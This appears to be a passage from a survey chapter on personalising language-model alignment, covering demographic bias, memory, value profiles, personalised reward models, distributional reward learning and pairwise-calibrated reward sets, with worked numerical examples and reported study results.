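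This is better evidence of a causal role, but the direction may represent the topics mentioned rather than the user's identity. Someone who discusses Black culture may be recommended related films because the model is continuing the subject. In some models, removing one trait also affected others. In Qwen3-8B, weakening the race direction could also reduce age-related recommendations, which might remove a useful adaptation for children.

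### Real conversations and current models

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) found much weaker effects in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, a follow-up using real conversations. They took conversations from PRISM and Community Alignment, whose participants had reported their own attributes, and added a question about salary, benefits, medical care, law or politics. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and the newer Qwen3.6 27B.

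Where salary advice differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. Individual conversations could change the recommended salary by up to $20,000. On the other subjects, even the most distinct groups got different answers to at most about 2.5 of 50 questions. The larger Kimi K2.6 was also poor at inferring users' attributes from a single conversation. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

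The topic of the conversation affected Gemma's salary recommendations more than the user's group did. The recommendations for two users differed by an average of $1,494 when they shared a group and a topic, $1,508 when only their group differed, and $1,678 when only their topic differed. Discussing luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while discussing a job search lowered it. Topics can still produce group differences, since younger people discussed job searches more often and received slightly lower recommendations.

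These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because six rounds of carefully chosen stereotypes provide much stronger clues than an ordinary conversation. But they suggest that constructed tests exaggerate how often a model infers a user's identity. The follow-up is also partly artificial, since the researchers added the advice questions to conversations in which they had not come up.

A model's answers also depend on how it learns a user's identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models with names, dialect, past conversations and explicit notes such as "User is a Black male". They measured how each clue changed the answers to thousands of requests for advice. The changes for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98 when the type of clue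 was the same, but the changes for a single group had a correlation of only 0.66 across different types of clue. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some clues appeared to favour Black users and others to disadvantage them, so a test with names alone can't establish how a model treats a group.

Some tests of newer models find little or no effect from identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) detected no racial or sex differences in short answers about treating pain, but its six main cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), speech models often recognised a speaker's gender but made little use of it in their answers.

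### Assistants with long-term memory

Memory could preserve a model's wrong guess about a user. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT saves facts when users ask it to and when it infers that something may be useful later. Users can review and delete what it saves.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models, including the recent GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 100 everyday decisions. It measured how often an answer omitted something the user needed, such as a carbon monoxide warning for someone setting up a generator. Saved notes about the user's identity had little effect on omissions, whether they recorded English as a second language, leaving school at 15, a low income or dyslexia. The largest increase was eight percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a user who spoke English as a second language.

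A saved preference for "short, simple answers" had a much larger effect. It raised the share of answers with an important omission from 16% to 64% for Gemini, from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. When a user mentioned in passing, during an unrelated chat, that they were anxious and bad with numbers, the models saved these as lasting traits in 78% to 100% of cases. Compared with the same chat without the remark, later omissions clearly increased only for DeepSeek V4 Pro, by eight percentage points.

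The experiment is reassuring about the four identities it tested, but it did not include race or gender, so it does not show whether current assistants still change university or neighbourhood recommendations according to race. With only 100 answers per model for each identity, it could also have missed small effects.

Current models also have trouble judging when a memory is relevant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and other models struggled to ignore irrelevant notes. In one example, a user's liking for lively reunions influenced gift suggestions for a cat. The way a system stores memories also affects how well it avoids unwanted personalisation, but the effect varies by model. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), replacing full past conversations with written notes lowered GPT-5.5's score on this measure from 75% to 71% but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's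 from 57% to 70%.

A model can still stereotype a user despite having a long record of their behaviour if it interprets that record through group expectations. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested whether leading models could infer preferences that users had revealed only indirectly in past conversations. The models were right 48.9% of the time when a preference matched a common stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against one. The user's own history should have mattered most in this last group, because the stereotype pointed to the wrong answer.

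## Learning from a person's own choices

A system can also learn from what a user has chosen, without asking which groups the user belongs to. The identification numbers in the study by Orlikowski and colleagues worked well for this, but only for people in the training data. To work for anyone else, a method must put the person's record into a form a model can use, such as a written description, a list of numbers or the past choices themselves.

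### Value profiles

A value profile is a short written description of a person's values, inferred from that person's earlier judgements. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, produce and use these profiles in two steps:

1. An encoder, which is a language model working from a prompt, reads some of a person's past ratings and writes the profile. A profile for someone who rates the toxicity of comments might mention a "high tolerance for offensive language".
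2. A decoder, which is a second language model, reads the profile and a new text. It gives a probability for each rating the person could choose.

The researchers trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. They left the encoder untrained so that its profiles would stay in ordinary language. Training both models together could have led the encoder to use odd phrases that helped the decoder but meant nothing to a reader.

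They compared giving the decoder a profile with giving it no information about the rater, the rater's demographic attributes, or the past ratings themselves. They measured usable information, which is how much a description reduces the decoder's average penalty on new ratings. The penalty is the same logarithmic one used to train reward models.

Suppose a decoder with no information about the rater always gives the actual rating a probability of 50%, for a penalty of 0.69. If a profile raises the probability to 60%, the penalty falls to 0.51, so the profile contains 0.18 of usable information. If the rater's past ratings raise it to 65% instead, they contain 0.26, and the profile has kept about 70% of their usable information. "Usable" means that this decoder can extract it. A better decoder might extract more from the same profile.

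The six datasets covered American opinions (from OpinionQA), hate speech, the toxicity of chatbot conversations, moral judgements, British opinions and people's choices between chatbot answers (from PRISM). Past ratings generally contained the most usable information, followed by profiles and then demographics. On the four largest datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the usable information in the ratings. Profiles written by two smaller models helped on only three of the four.

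Demographics added little except on OpinionQA, where they were more informative than profiles. Party affiliation, one of the recorded attributes, predicts political answers well. Combining demographics with a profile generally gave the best predictions, so each contained information the other lacked.

The evidence is weakest for PRISM, the task closest to training a chatbot, where the sample had only 8,000 choices and the results were too noisy for a confident comparison. In the moral dataset, each "rater" was a single value, right or duty rather than a person, which made it unusually easy to describe in a sentence.

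### How many types of rater there are

If many people make similar judgments, a few shared profiles could replace thousands of individual ones. To test this, Sorensen and colleagues searched 100 profiles for the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings when each person was assigned the closest fit. A new person joins the group whose profile best predicts their past ratings. People can be grouped this way even if they haven't rated the same texts.

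Two profiles kept 60% of the usable information in people's ratings on chatbot toxicity and 51% on OpinionQA. Eight profiles did about as well as giving everyone their own. Shared profiles kept at least 20% on hate speech and moral judgements but were clearly worse than individual ones. The number of types of people therefore seems to depend on the subject, although the search may have missed better groupings for the last two datasets.

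The groups were also more predictive than the best single demographic attribute. Dividing people into two groups worked better than grouping them by country on chatbot toxicity, and four groups worked better than religiosity on hate speech and political ideology on OpinionQA. The toxicity groups differed mainly in how easily people took offence. They cut across every recorded demographic category, so sorting the raters by age or gender would have missed their main disagreement.

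### Representing a user as a list of numbers

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the written profile with a list of numbers, z, whose meanings nobody chooses beforehand. An encoder network takes a few of a user's preference comparisons and estimates a range of plausible values for z, which is wide when those comparisons give little information about the user. The reward model then takes z as an extra input, so r(a) in the Bradley–Terry formula becomes r(a, z), and the same answer can have different scores for different users. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to make each user's choices probable, with a penalty for estimates of z that are far from a common starting distribution.

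The language experiments used only simulated users. Each had one priority, such as helpfulness or honesty, and always chose the answer that scored higher on it. The table gives the share of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

| Simulated users | Language model | Ordinary reward model | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Two | Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 76.4% |
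| Four | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The researchers had removed the comparisons on which all users agreed, so an ordinary reward model could hardly do better than chance. The improvement also shrank from 25 percentage points to 8 when the number of user types rose from two to four. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to create their own data because no large, realistic dataset of varied preferences existed. Their language experiments covered only the reward model. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also trains the answer-writing model to respond to z.

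*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses a more restricted description of each user. It represents answers as points in a space and assumes that each user prefers the answer closer to their own ideal point. That ideal point is a weighted mix of a few prototypes shared by all users, such as 70% of one and 30% of another. For a new user, the system keeps the prototypes and learns only the weights, which takes far fewer choices than learning a whole reward model.

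PAL did very well when the researchers created the disagreement themselves. They added colour filters to pictures and simulated users who liked different colours. PAL predicted 95.2% of these users' choices, compared with 75.4% for a model that treated everyone alike. When real annotators chose between summaries, PAL predicted 59.7% of choices with five prototypes and 59.3% with one. Chen and colleagues attribute the small difference to the data, because the annotators had followed strict instructions and kept their jobs only if they agreed often enough with the researchers who collected it. That is plausible, but these results don't show that PAL can find differences between real people's preferences for text.

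### Adapting from a few examples

A person's choices can also go directly into the language model's prompt. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) train a model to use them this way in *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization). In each round of training, the model receives a few of one user's comparisons and learns to favour the answer that the same user preferred on a different question. After training on many users, the model can adapt to a new one without further training. In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer.

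This requires many choices from each of many users, so the researchers used language models to generate more than a million preferences. They found that the simulated users had to be both varied and consistent. If a description did not make clear whether the user would prefer a vegan recipe or a steakhouse, they added details until it did.

For 1,500 simulated users, judges compared each method's answers with those of the original Llama 3.2 3B. FSPO won 82.6% of these comparisons, and the version of FSPO that first writes a description of the user won 90.3%. A model that received the user's true description won 90.9%. The original model with the same choices in its prompt, but without the new training, won 63.2%.

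The researchers then tested FSPO on 50 real people, each of whom made some choices and then judged answers to 11 new questions. Participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on the same kind of data 72% of the time. This is better evidence than most methods have, but some of the improvement may not come from personalisation. In the simulated test, a model given ordinary preference training with the same objective beat the original model 72.4% of the time, and the human study did not include that preference-trained model. Singh and colleagues also kept to subjects such as travel and left out questions of value, where adapting to a user is most disputed.

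### Comparing the methods on real users

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, compared several of these methods on real users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They kept users with at least five comparisons and favoured pairs of answers on which automated judges disagreed, which makes the test hard. Their own method, SynthesizeMe, has a language model guess why a user made each choice, keeps the reasoning that helps predict the user's other choices, and turns it into a written persona. These are the results for PRISM users with Llama 3.1 8B:

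| Method | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Prompted model, no information about the user | 52.8% |
| Prompted model with demographics | 54.1% |
| Prompted model with SynthesizeMe | 55.2% |
| PAL | 54.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.2% |
| Ordinary reward model, same for everyone | 64.3% |
| Ordinary reward model with SynthesizeMe personas | 63.1% |

The best predictor used no information about the individual. It had the advantage of learning from the full datasets, including users with too few choices for the personalised methods. Even so, adding personas to it did not help in this case, and any gains across all six combinations of model and dataset were within the margin of error. Each person's preferences evidently overlap heavily with what most people like, so a personalised method that learns these shared preferences badly loses more accuracy than it gains from personalisation.

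Ryan and colleagues conclude that past choices are more useful than demographics. In the fairest comparison, which is between prompted models, the result depended on model size. SynthesizeMe, their method based on past choices, beat demographics by 3.9 percentage points with a 70-billion-parameter model and by 1.2 with an 8-billion one, but lost by 2.7 with a 3-billion one. Accuracy also rose with the number of choices, by about 0.8 percentage points per additional comparison on Chatbot Arena. Larger models are not reliably better, however, since *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that a reward model's size was a poor guide to how well it predicted individual preferences.

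### What a few choices leave open

A user who picks the short answer to a question about necklaces may like brevity, or may like being left to decide for herself. Both explanations fit her choice, but they lead to different predictions about whether she would like a short answer that tells her to buy gold. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution. More choices help, but slowly. Four comparisons have only 16 possible patterns of response, so they cannot distinguish more than 16 kinds of user. An encoder that has to write a profile from them may pick one of several sets of values that fit.

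Models often guess wrong about users from real conversations. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model list users' lasting traits from their chat histories, then asked other people whether the evidence supported each one. The share of traits that these judges rejected or doubted was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for the synthetic ones researchers usually test on. Over half of the doubtful traits were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. Others came from confusing the task with the person, as when the model concluded from a fictional cover letter that a user had five years of marketing experience.

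Some of these errors are easy to repair. In a trial with 250 traits, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90% after a small classifier flagged weakly supported traits and the model revised them. But accurate traits don't guarantee a better answer. In 54.6% of cases, people judged an answer that used relevant traits no better than a generic one, while automated judges rated the personalised answers much more favourably than people did. The people judging were not the users, who might have noticed benefits that a stranger would miss.

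Even a correct profile may not apply to the next request. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that the same person may want different answers in different situations and at different times. A beginner who chose simple explanations of statistics in January may find them tedious by June. Giving recent choices more weight would help with such changes, but it would leave even fewer choices to learn from.

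A user's choices also reveal her preferences only among the answers she was offered. If every reply she saw was secular, her choices cannot show that she wanted a religious one.

### Starting with a new user

A new user has no record of past choices. The usual remedy is to ask the user questions, but language models are not reliably good at this. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, cite a finding that 29% of models' attempts to ask about preferences led to responses that suited the user less well than a generic response.

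The CAPE method uses the fact that some preferences tend to go together. Suppose half of all users are one type and half another. Technical terms appeal to 80% of the first type and 20% of the second, while research citations appeal to 70% of the first and 10% of the second. Before asking anything, the system estimates a 40% chance that a new user wants citations. If she says she wants technical terms, the probability that she belongs to the first type rises from 50% to 80%, and the estimate for citations rises to 58% without the system asking about them. CAPE chooses each question by how much the reply is likely to reveal about all of the user's preferences.

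After five questions, CAPE's answers achieved 80.8% alignment with the preferences of simulated users, compared with 68.5% for a much larger model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. CAPE does not assign people to demographic groups, but it needs complete preference profiles from earlier users and a list of about 15 criteria for each task, so someone still has to choose the value dimensions in advance.

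Bose and colleagues note that the new-user problem returns whenever a familiar user starts an unfamiliar kind of task. Someone who likes rigorous derivations in mathematics may want intuitive explanations in biology, and a long record of their choices in mathematics is little help in predicting what they want in biology.

A language model can also supply the starting guess. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) reports that starting this way predicted new users' choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than starting with no information. The tests involved choices such as beer and transport, so the benefit for chatbot answers is unknown.

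### Choosing whom to ask

Developers who can afford only a limited number of human judgements also have to decide whose to collect. A common way to save money is to have a language model predict most people's choices, but it predicts some people worse than others. *Who Should We Listen to More?*, from October 2026, proposes a rule for spending the budget. It ranks each possible question to a person by the product of three quantities:

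- the model's expected error on that question, estimated with the help of other models
- a fixed weight for the person, which developers can raise for a group they want to favour
- a factor that is larger for people whose preferences the training data currently represent less accurately

The developers set the strength of the last factor. Accuracy in the study runs from 0 to 1. At the main setting, correcting an error for someone at 0.75 counts about 1.6 times as much as correcting the same error for someone at 0.85. After each question, the rule updates the person's expected accuracy, which shifts priority to other people.

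Replacing 20% of the predicted choices in a model's training data with true ones, selected by the new rule, achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement from replacing all of them. The best existing method tested achieved 50% to 59%.

Favouring one group can harm the others. When the researchers doubled the weight of a randomly chosen 10% of people and turned off the extra help for people the data represented badly, the favoured group received more than a third of the budget. The data then represented that group much more accurately and everyone else less accurately. With the extra help turned on, the favoured group still gained about four percentage points, and the average fell by no more than 0.2 points. These figures describe the training data, and the effect of the settings on the trained models was small. In the two regional datasets where the researchers compared four settings after training,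 the choice changed the models' accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, so it mattered much less than using the rule at all.

The people were synthetic personas, and "asking" one meant looking up an answer that a language model had already generated. Thirteen human raters judged how well some of the final answers suited the personas. On average, they ranked the new method level with training on all the true choices, though they ranked the new method first less often (27% against 38%). No study has yet shown that the rule works with real people, who have to be found, paid and persuaded to answer.

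### Profiles that their owners can read

A value profile can reveal demographic information, such as a person's politics, without mentioning it. When Sorensen and colleagues grouped OpinionQA respondents by their answers alone, one group consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives. The researchers acknowledge that people may not want their values exposed. Assigning users to a few shared profiles would reveal less about each of them but would be somewhat less accurate.

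Sorensen and colleagues reply that the owner of a written profile can read and change it. A user who finds "prefers simple explanations" in her profile can delete that phrase, which she could not do with the list of numbers in variational preference learning. She could also write the profile herself and decide what to disclose. The researchers add that people can choose their values to some extent, unlike their age or country of birth, so it may be fairer to represent them by values they endorse.

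Editing a profile is useful only if the decoder responds to the words as a reader would expect. To test this, the researchers showed Gemini two profiles and two sets of predictions and asked it to match them. For a question about refusing a vaccine, one profile stressed individual liberty and the other the collective good. Gemini was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. But the test used the pairs of profiles whose predictions differed most, and no person took part, so it does not show what happens when a user makes a small correction.

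Readable profiles can also be too vague to correct. Ryan and colleagues compared SynthesizeMe's personas with what PRISM users had said they wanted from an AI system. With the largest model, an automated judge rated a persona a strong match for its own user 56% of the time and for a randomly chosen user about 46% of the time. Many of the descriptions evidently suit almost anyone. A user who reads that she values clear and accurate answers has little reason to object, even if the profile misses what distinguishes her from other people.

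## Representing disagreement without identifying groups

Learning from a person's past choices requires a record of who made each judgement, which many preference datasets lack. But if several annotators judge the same pair of answers, even anonymous data show how they split. A model can preserve that split without linking it to any person or group.

### A range of scores for each answer

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed as a remedy for hidden context, gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In one version, the model outputs an average score μ and a standard deviation s, which together describe a normal distribution. The probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b is then

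P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the formula gives 76%. If both standard deviations are 3, it gives 59%. A second version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores, so it can also represent an answer that some people rate very high and others very low.

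The researchers tested both versions on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, without telling the model which standard applied to each comparison. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' averages. The method attributes the remaining variation, the spread around each answer's average, to hidden context. In the first version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness judgements alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture. In the second, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower r² for the mixture shows that both versions detected the influence of something the model could not see.

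The spread also helped against jailbreaks. One jailbreak prompt asks for an encyclopedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher average score than the refusal but also a wider spread, because the two standards conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore ranked answers by a pessimistic score, the 1st percentile of each answer's distribution, which is μ − 2.33s for a normal distribution. In the second version, pessimistic scoring reduced the share of jailbreak prompts on which the harmful answer ranked above the refusal from 32% to 13%, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68%.

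Pessimistic scoring is better suited to safety than to pluralism, because it penalises any answer that divides people. Suppose a religious reply to a grieving user has an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a bland reply has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Their pessimistic scores are −1.33 and 0.27, so the bland reply ranks higher despite its lower average.

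A wide spread of scores doesn't show who disagrees or why. Different values, different instructions and lapses of attention can all produce it. The method also treats the scores of two answers as independent, so it cannot show that the readers who love a long answer also hate the short one.

### Giving the spread a fixed scale

Comparisons alone do not determine the size of the spread. If two answers have average scores of 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 1, the predicted preference for the first is 76%. It is also 76% if the averages are 10 and 0 and the standard deviations are 10. Because people compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt could have its own scale. A larger spread on one prompt than on another therefore does not prove that the first divides people more.

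Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, fix the scale with two quality thresholds. Suppose 84% of judgements put an answer above a threshold of 0 and 50% put it above a threshold of 1. The only normal distribution that fits both facts has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. The researchers proved that two thresholds are enough whenever the threshold labels and the comparisons reflect the same underlying scores.

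Existing datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with another reward model or with DeepSeek models acting as judges. They tested versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref. On the RewardBench benchmark, an ordinary reward model was 72% accurate, a model that learned averages and spreads from comparisons alone was 73% accurate, and the versions with thresholds were 78% to 82% accurate. On a second benchmark, two of the three threshold versions did worse than the ordinary model.

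These results are weak evidence about disagreement. Both benchmarks test whether a model picks the preferred answer, and every model in the comparison that received the extra labels also learned a spread. The improvement may therefore come only from the judgement of the stronger models that supplied the labels. Those labels also did not come from the people who disagreed, so the learned spread may be wider or narrower than the actual spread of human opinion.

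### Pairwise calibration

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward function with a small set of them. Each function ranks answers consistently, like one imaginary annotator, and has a weight. The weights add up to 1. Pairwise calibration is the property that the share of reward functions preferring an answer matches the share of people who do. For answers a and b, the set's share is

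q(a, b) = sum of the weights of all functions that score a above b

If p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer answer a to answer b, the set's calibration error is the average of (q − p)² over prompts and pairs of answers. A set is ε-pairwise calibrated if this error is at most ε.

Suppose 70% of people prefer the short necklace answer to the long one, and the set has ten equally weighted functions. The set is perfectly calibrated on this pair if seven functions score the short answer higher. If eight do, the squared error is 0.1², or 0.01. A single function has to favour one answer, so its squared error is at least 0.3², or 0.09.

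A Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 70% preference for the short answer by making the score gap 0.85. But a language model trained to maximise that one score may almost never give the long answer. Developers can instead use ten scoring functions to train ten language models, three of which favour the long answer.

### How many functions a set needs

The number of functions needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the size of the population. The proof starts by picking k annotators at random and using each one's preferences as a reward function. If 70% of the population prefers the short answer, the share among the k annotators varies around 70%, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 / k. For any split, the variance is at most 1/(4k). This bounds the average squared error over all possible random picks, so at least one pick must have a squared error within the bound. Setting k to 1/(4ε),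 rounded up, gives a squared error of at most ε. Twenty-five functions are enough for a squared error of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical miss of ten percentage points.

The proof shows that a good set exists, but developers can't build it this way because they never see anyone's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues also proved that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P equals NP. This holds even with a single prompt and exact knowledge of how people split on every pair of answers. With ten answers there are 45 pairs, and some set of at most 46 functions always matches the splits on all of them, but there are about 3.6 million possible rankings to choose from. Some lists of splits are impossible, since if everyone prefers A to B and B to C, nobody can prefer C to A. Even deciding whether any population could have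 produced a given list is hard. The hardness result concerns perfect calibration, so it doesn't rule out practical methods that come close.

### Removing extreme functions

A calibrated set can contain a function that most people would find objectionable. Halpern and colleagues measure how objectionable a function is by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator on a random comparison. A function is an outlier if its disagreement rate exceeds β times the lowest achievable rate, plus (β + 1)√ε. Developers choose β, which must be at least 2. The researchers prove that outliers have at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and that removing them leaves an error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

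Suppose the best possible function disagrees with people 10% of the time, ε is 0.0001 and β is 5. A function is then an outlier if it disagrees more than 56% of the time. Outliers have at most a quarter of the weight, and removing them leaves an error of at most 0.068. Developers can find them without new human judgements by comparing each function with the rest of the set.

The guarantee is much weaker where people disagree a lot. In MultiPref, the average majority is 63%, so even the best function fails to match people's preferences about 37% of the time. With β at 3, the cut-off would exceed 100%, so no function could count as an outlier. Removing outliers also reduces pluralism, because a small minority with consistently unusual preferences looks the same as an extreme function.

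### Training a set and measuring its error

The practical training method adds one function at a time:

1. Developers train a reward model on the share of annotators who preferred each answer. Ordinary training often keeps only the majority's choice.
2. They subtract the set's predicted share from the real one. If 70% of people prefer the short answer and the first function also does, the set predicts 100% and the remaining error is −30 percentage points.
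3. They train another reward model on these remaining errors, which pushes it towards preferences that the set has missed.
4. They readjust all the weights, then repeat steps 2 to 4 until the error on separate validation data stops falling.

There is no proof that this produces a well-calibrated set. Halpern and colleagues tested it by training eight functions, based on Llama 3 8B, on each of four datasets. They compared the results with the lowest error that a single function could achieve, which it would reach by always siding with the majority. Sets of two to four functions had a lower error on new prompts, and the improvement levelled off at about six.

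The comparison sets a low bar, because two equally weighted functions, one the exact reverse of the other, always predict a 50/50 split. They contain no information about people's preferences, yet they beat the best single function whenever the average majority is below 75%. That majority was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so beating a single function on those datasets proves little. The results are more informative for PersonalLLM (76%), though its ten annotators were other reward models, and for a set of Reddit summaries (84%), which had human annotators but only 3,217 comparisons.

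The functions ranked answers differently, but their favourite answers were often close in substance. For "Is the bible based upon facts?", all five published favourites were cautious and neutral, differing mainly in length and emphasis. One model had generated all the candidates, so the functions could choose only among the views in its answers. Nobody asked people whether the resulting set represented them.

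### Three ways to use the set

Once developers have trained a language model on each reward function, they can use the set for each of the three kinds of pluralism:

- For Overton pluralism, every model answers the prompt. The system shows the answers side by side or combines them into one.
- For steerable pluralism, the system picks the model that best fits a preference the user has stated.
- For distributional pluralism, the system picks a model at random in proportion to its weight. In the necklace example, about 30% of requests go to a model that favours the long answer.

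The steerable use needs an extra step because the functions are unlabelled, so someone has to work out which answers each one ranks higher. The distributional use is the most direct, but the match is only approximate, because calibration concerns how the functions rank pairs, and RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model can stop a language model from always giving the answer its function ranks highest.

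Halpern and colleagues keep the set small partly to limit personalisation, which they fear could create echo chambers. They also accept that for some highly contested questions, a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than any of the three.

### What pairwise totals cannot show

Suppose people split evenly between long and short replies, and also between religious and secular ones. Two very different populations could produce these totals:

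| Preferred reply | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Long and religious | 50% | 0% |
| Short and secular | 50% | 0% |
| Long and secular | 0% | 50% |
| Short and religious | 0% | 50% |
| **Total preferring long** | 50% | 50% |
| **Total preferring religious** | 50% | 50% |

A set with one function for each type in population 2 is perfectly calibrated on both choices for population 1, but no function in the set matches the full preferences of anyone in population 1. If developers use the set for population 1, a user who asks for a religious reply gets a short one, although every religious person in that population prefers long replies.

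Different sets of rankings can produce the same pairwise totals, even for a single prompt with three answers. If half of people rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50/50 and B is nobody's first choice. If all six possible rankings are equally common, every pair still splits 50/50, but B is the first choice of a third of people. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot distinguish these two cases. They aim only to find some set of rankings that matches the pairwise totals, and suggest that asking people to rank several answers would reveal more.

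A 50/50 split is ambiguous. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes random choices, stable disagreement, and forced choices by people who have no preference. Asking the same person twice and allowing "no preference" as an answer would separate these cases.

| Cause of a 50/50 split | Two people disagree | One person changes their choice when asked again | "No preference", if allowed |
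|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two groups with firm, opposite views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer should respond to disagreement according to its cause, averaging out random choices, adapting to firm differences and perhaps asking for more detail when nobody has a preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, and their proof assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given that person's underlying view. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make random choices look like firm views.

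### What a little annotator information adds

Repeated judgements can also improve a model that has to give everyone the same answer. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) want such a model to maximise the average reward across user types. DPO can fail to do this even with unlimited comparisons. In one example, a third of people rate a long summary 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. Another third reverse the scores for long and short, and the rest rate the medium summary 1 and the other two 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but DPO prefers medium because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons.

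A proof extending the impossibility result of Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that no method can always rank answers by average reward from anonymous comparisons. Suppose half of people value answer A over answer B by 4 and the other half value B over A by 1, so A's average advantage is 1.5. A wins 63% of comparisons, from which an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would estimate an advantage of only 0.51. Linking two judgements to the same person helps by revealing the disagreement. If everyone had the same preferences, one person asked twice would choose A both times 39% of the time. In this example the figure is 52%, because people's preferences differ.

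Shirali and colleagues use this excess to estimate how much rewards vary between people, then correct DPO's predicted probabilities. In a simulation with three types of user, the correction moved the model away from compromise answers and towards those with the highest average reward. But the correction is approximate and works best when differences between people are modest.

An exact method needs much more information because it requires a judgement from every type of user on every comparison. It then uses only the cases where all types agree. In the example with advantages of 4 and −1, both types choose A 26.4% of the time and both choose B 1.3% of the time. The ratio of these two rates is about 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3. Dividing by two, the number of types, gives 1.5, the true average advantage.

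Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, a method meant to account for disagreement must discard every case of it if its loss function trains the language model directly and is guaranteed to find the best average. If ten types each choose at random between two responses, they all agree only about 0.2% of the time, so almost all the data would be discarded.

The researchers tested the exact method on three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. But they resampled the users' choices until all three types agreed on each comparison, which would be expensive or impossible with real people. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores would avoid discarding data, but would again require knowing everyone's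 type.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculated how many times each person must repeat a comparison to rank language models by average utility. A simple method needs about four times as many repeats per person each time the smallest difference it must detect is halved. Better methods add only a fixed number of repeats with each halving. One of them varies the number of repeats at random, so that most people make few comparisons and a few make many, and the average number does not grow as the difference shrinks. Even this method needs more repeats than existing platforms usually collect. In January 2024, Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and these were not repeats of the same comparison. The calculations also assume that developers know how consistently people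 choose.

### Training on survey shares

Opinion surveys also record disagreement, because they report the share of people who gave each answer. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to reproduce these shares. In one question from OpinionQA, 54% of respondents called education spending a top priority, 34% an important one and 8% a lower one, while 4% opposed an increase. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of its probability for each option, weighted by the share of respondents who chose it, so the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those shares.

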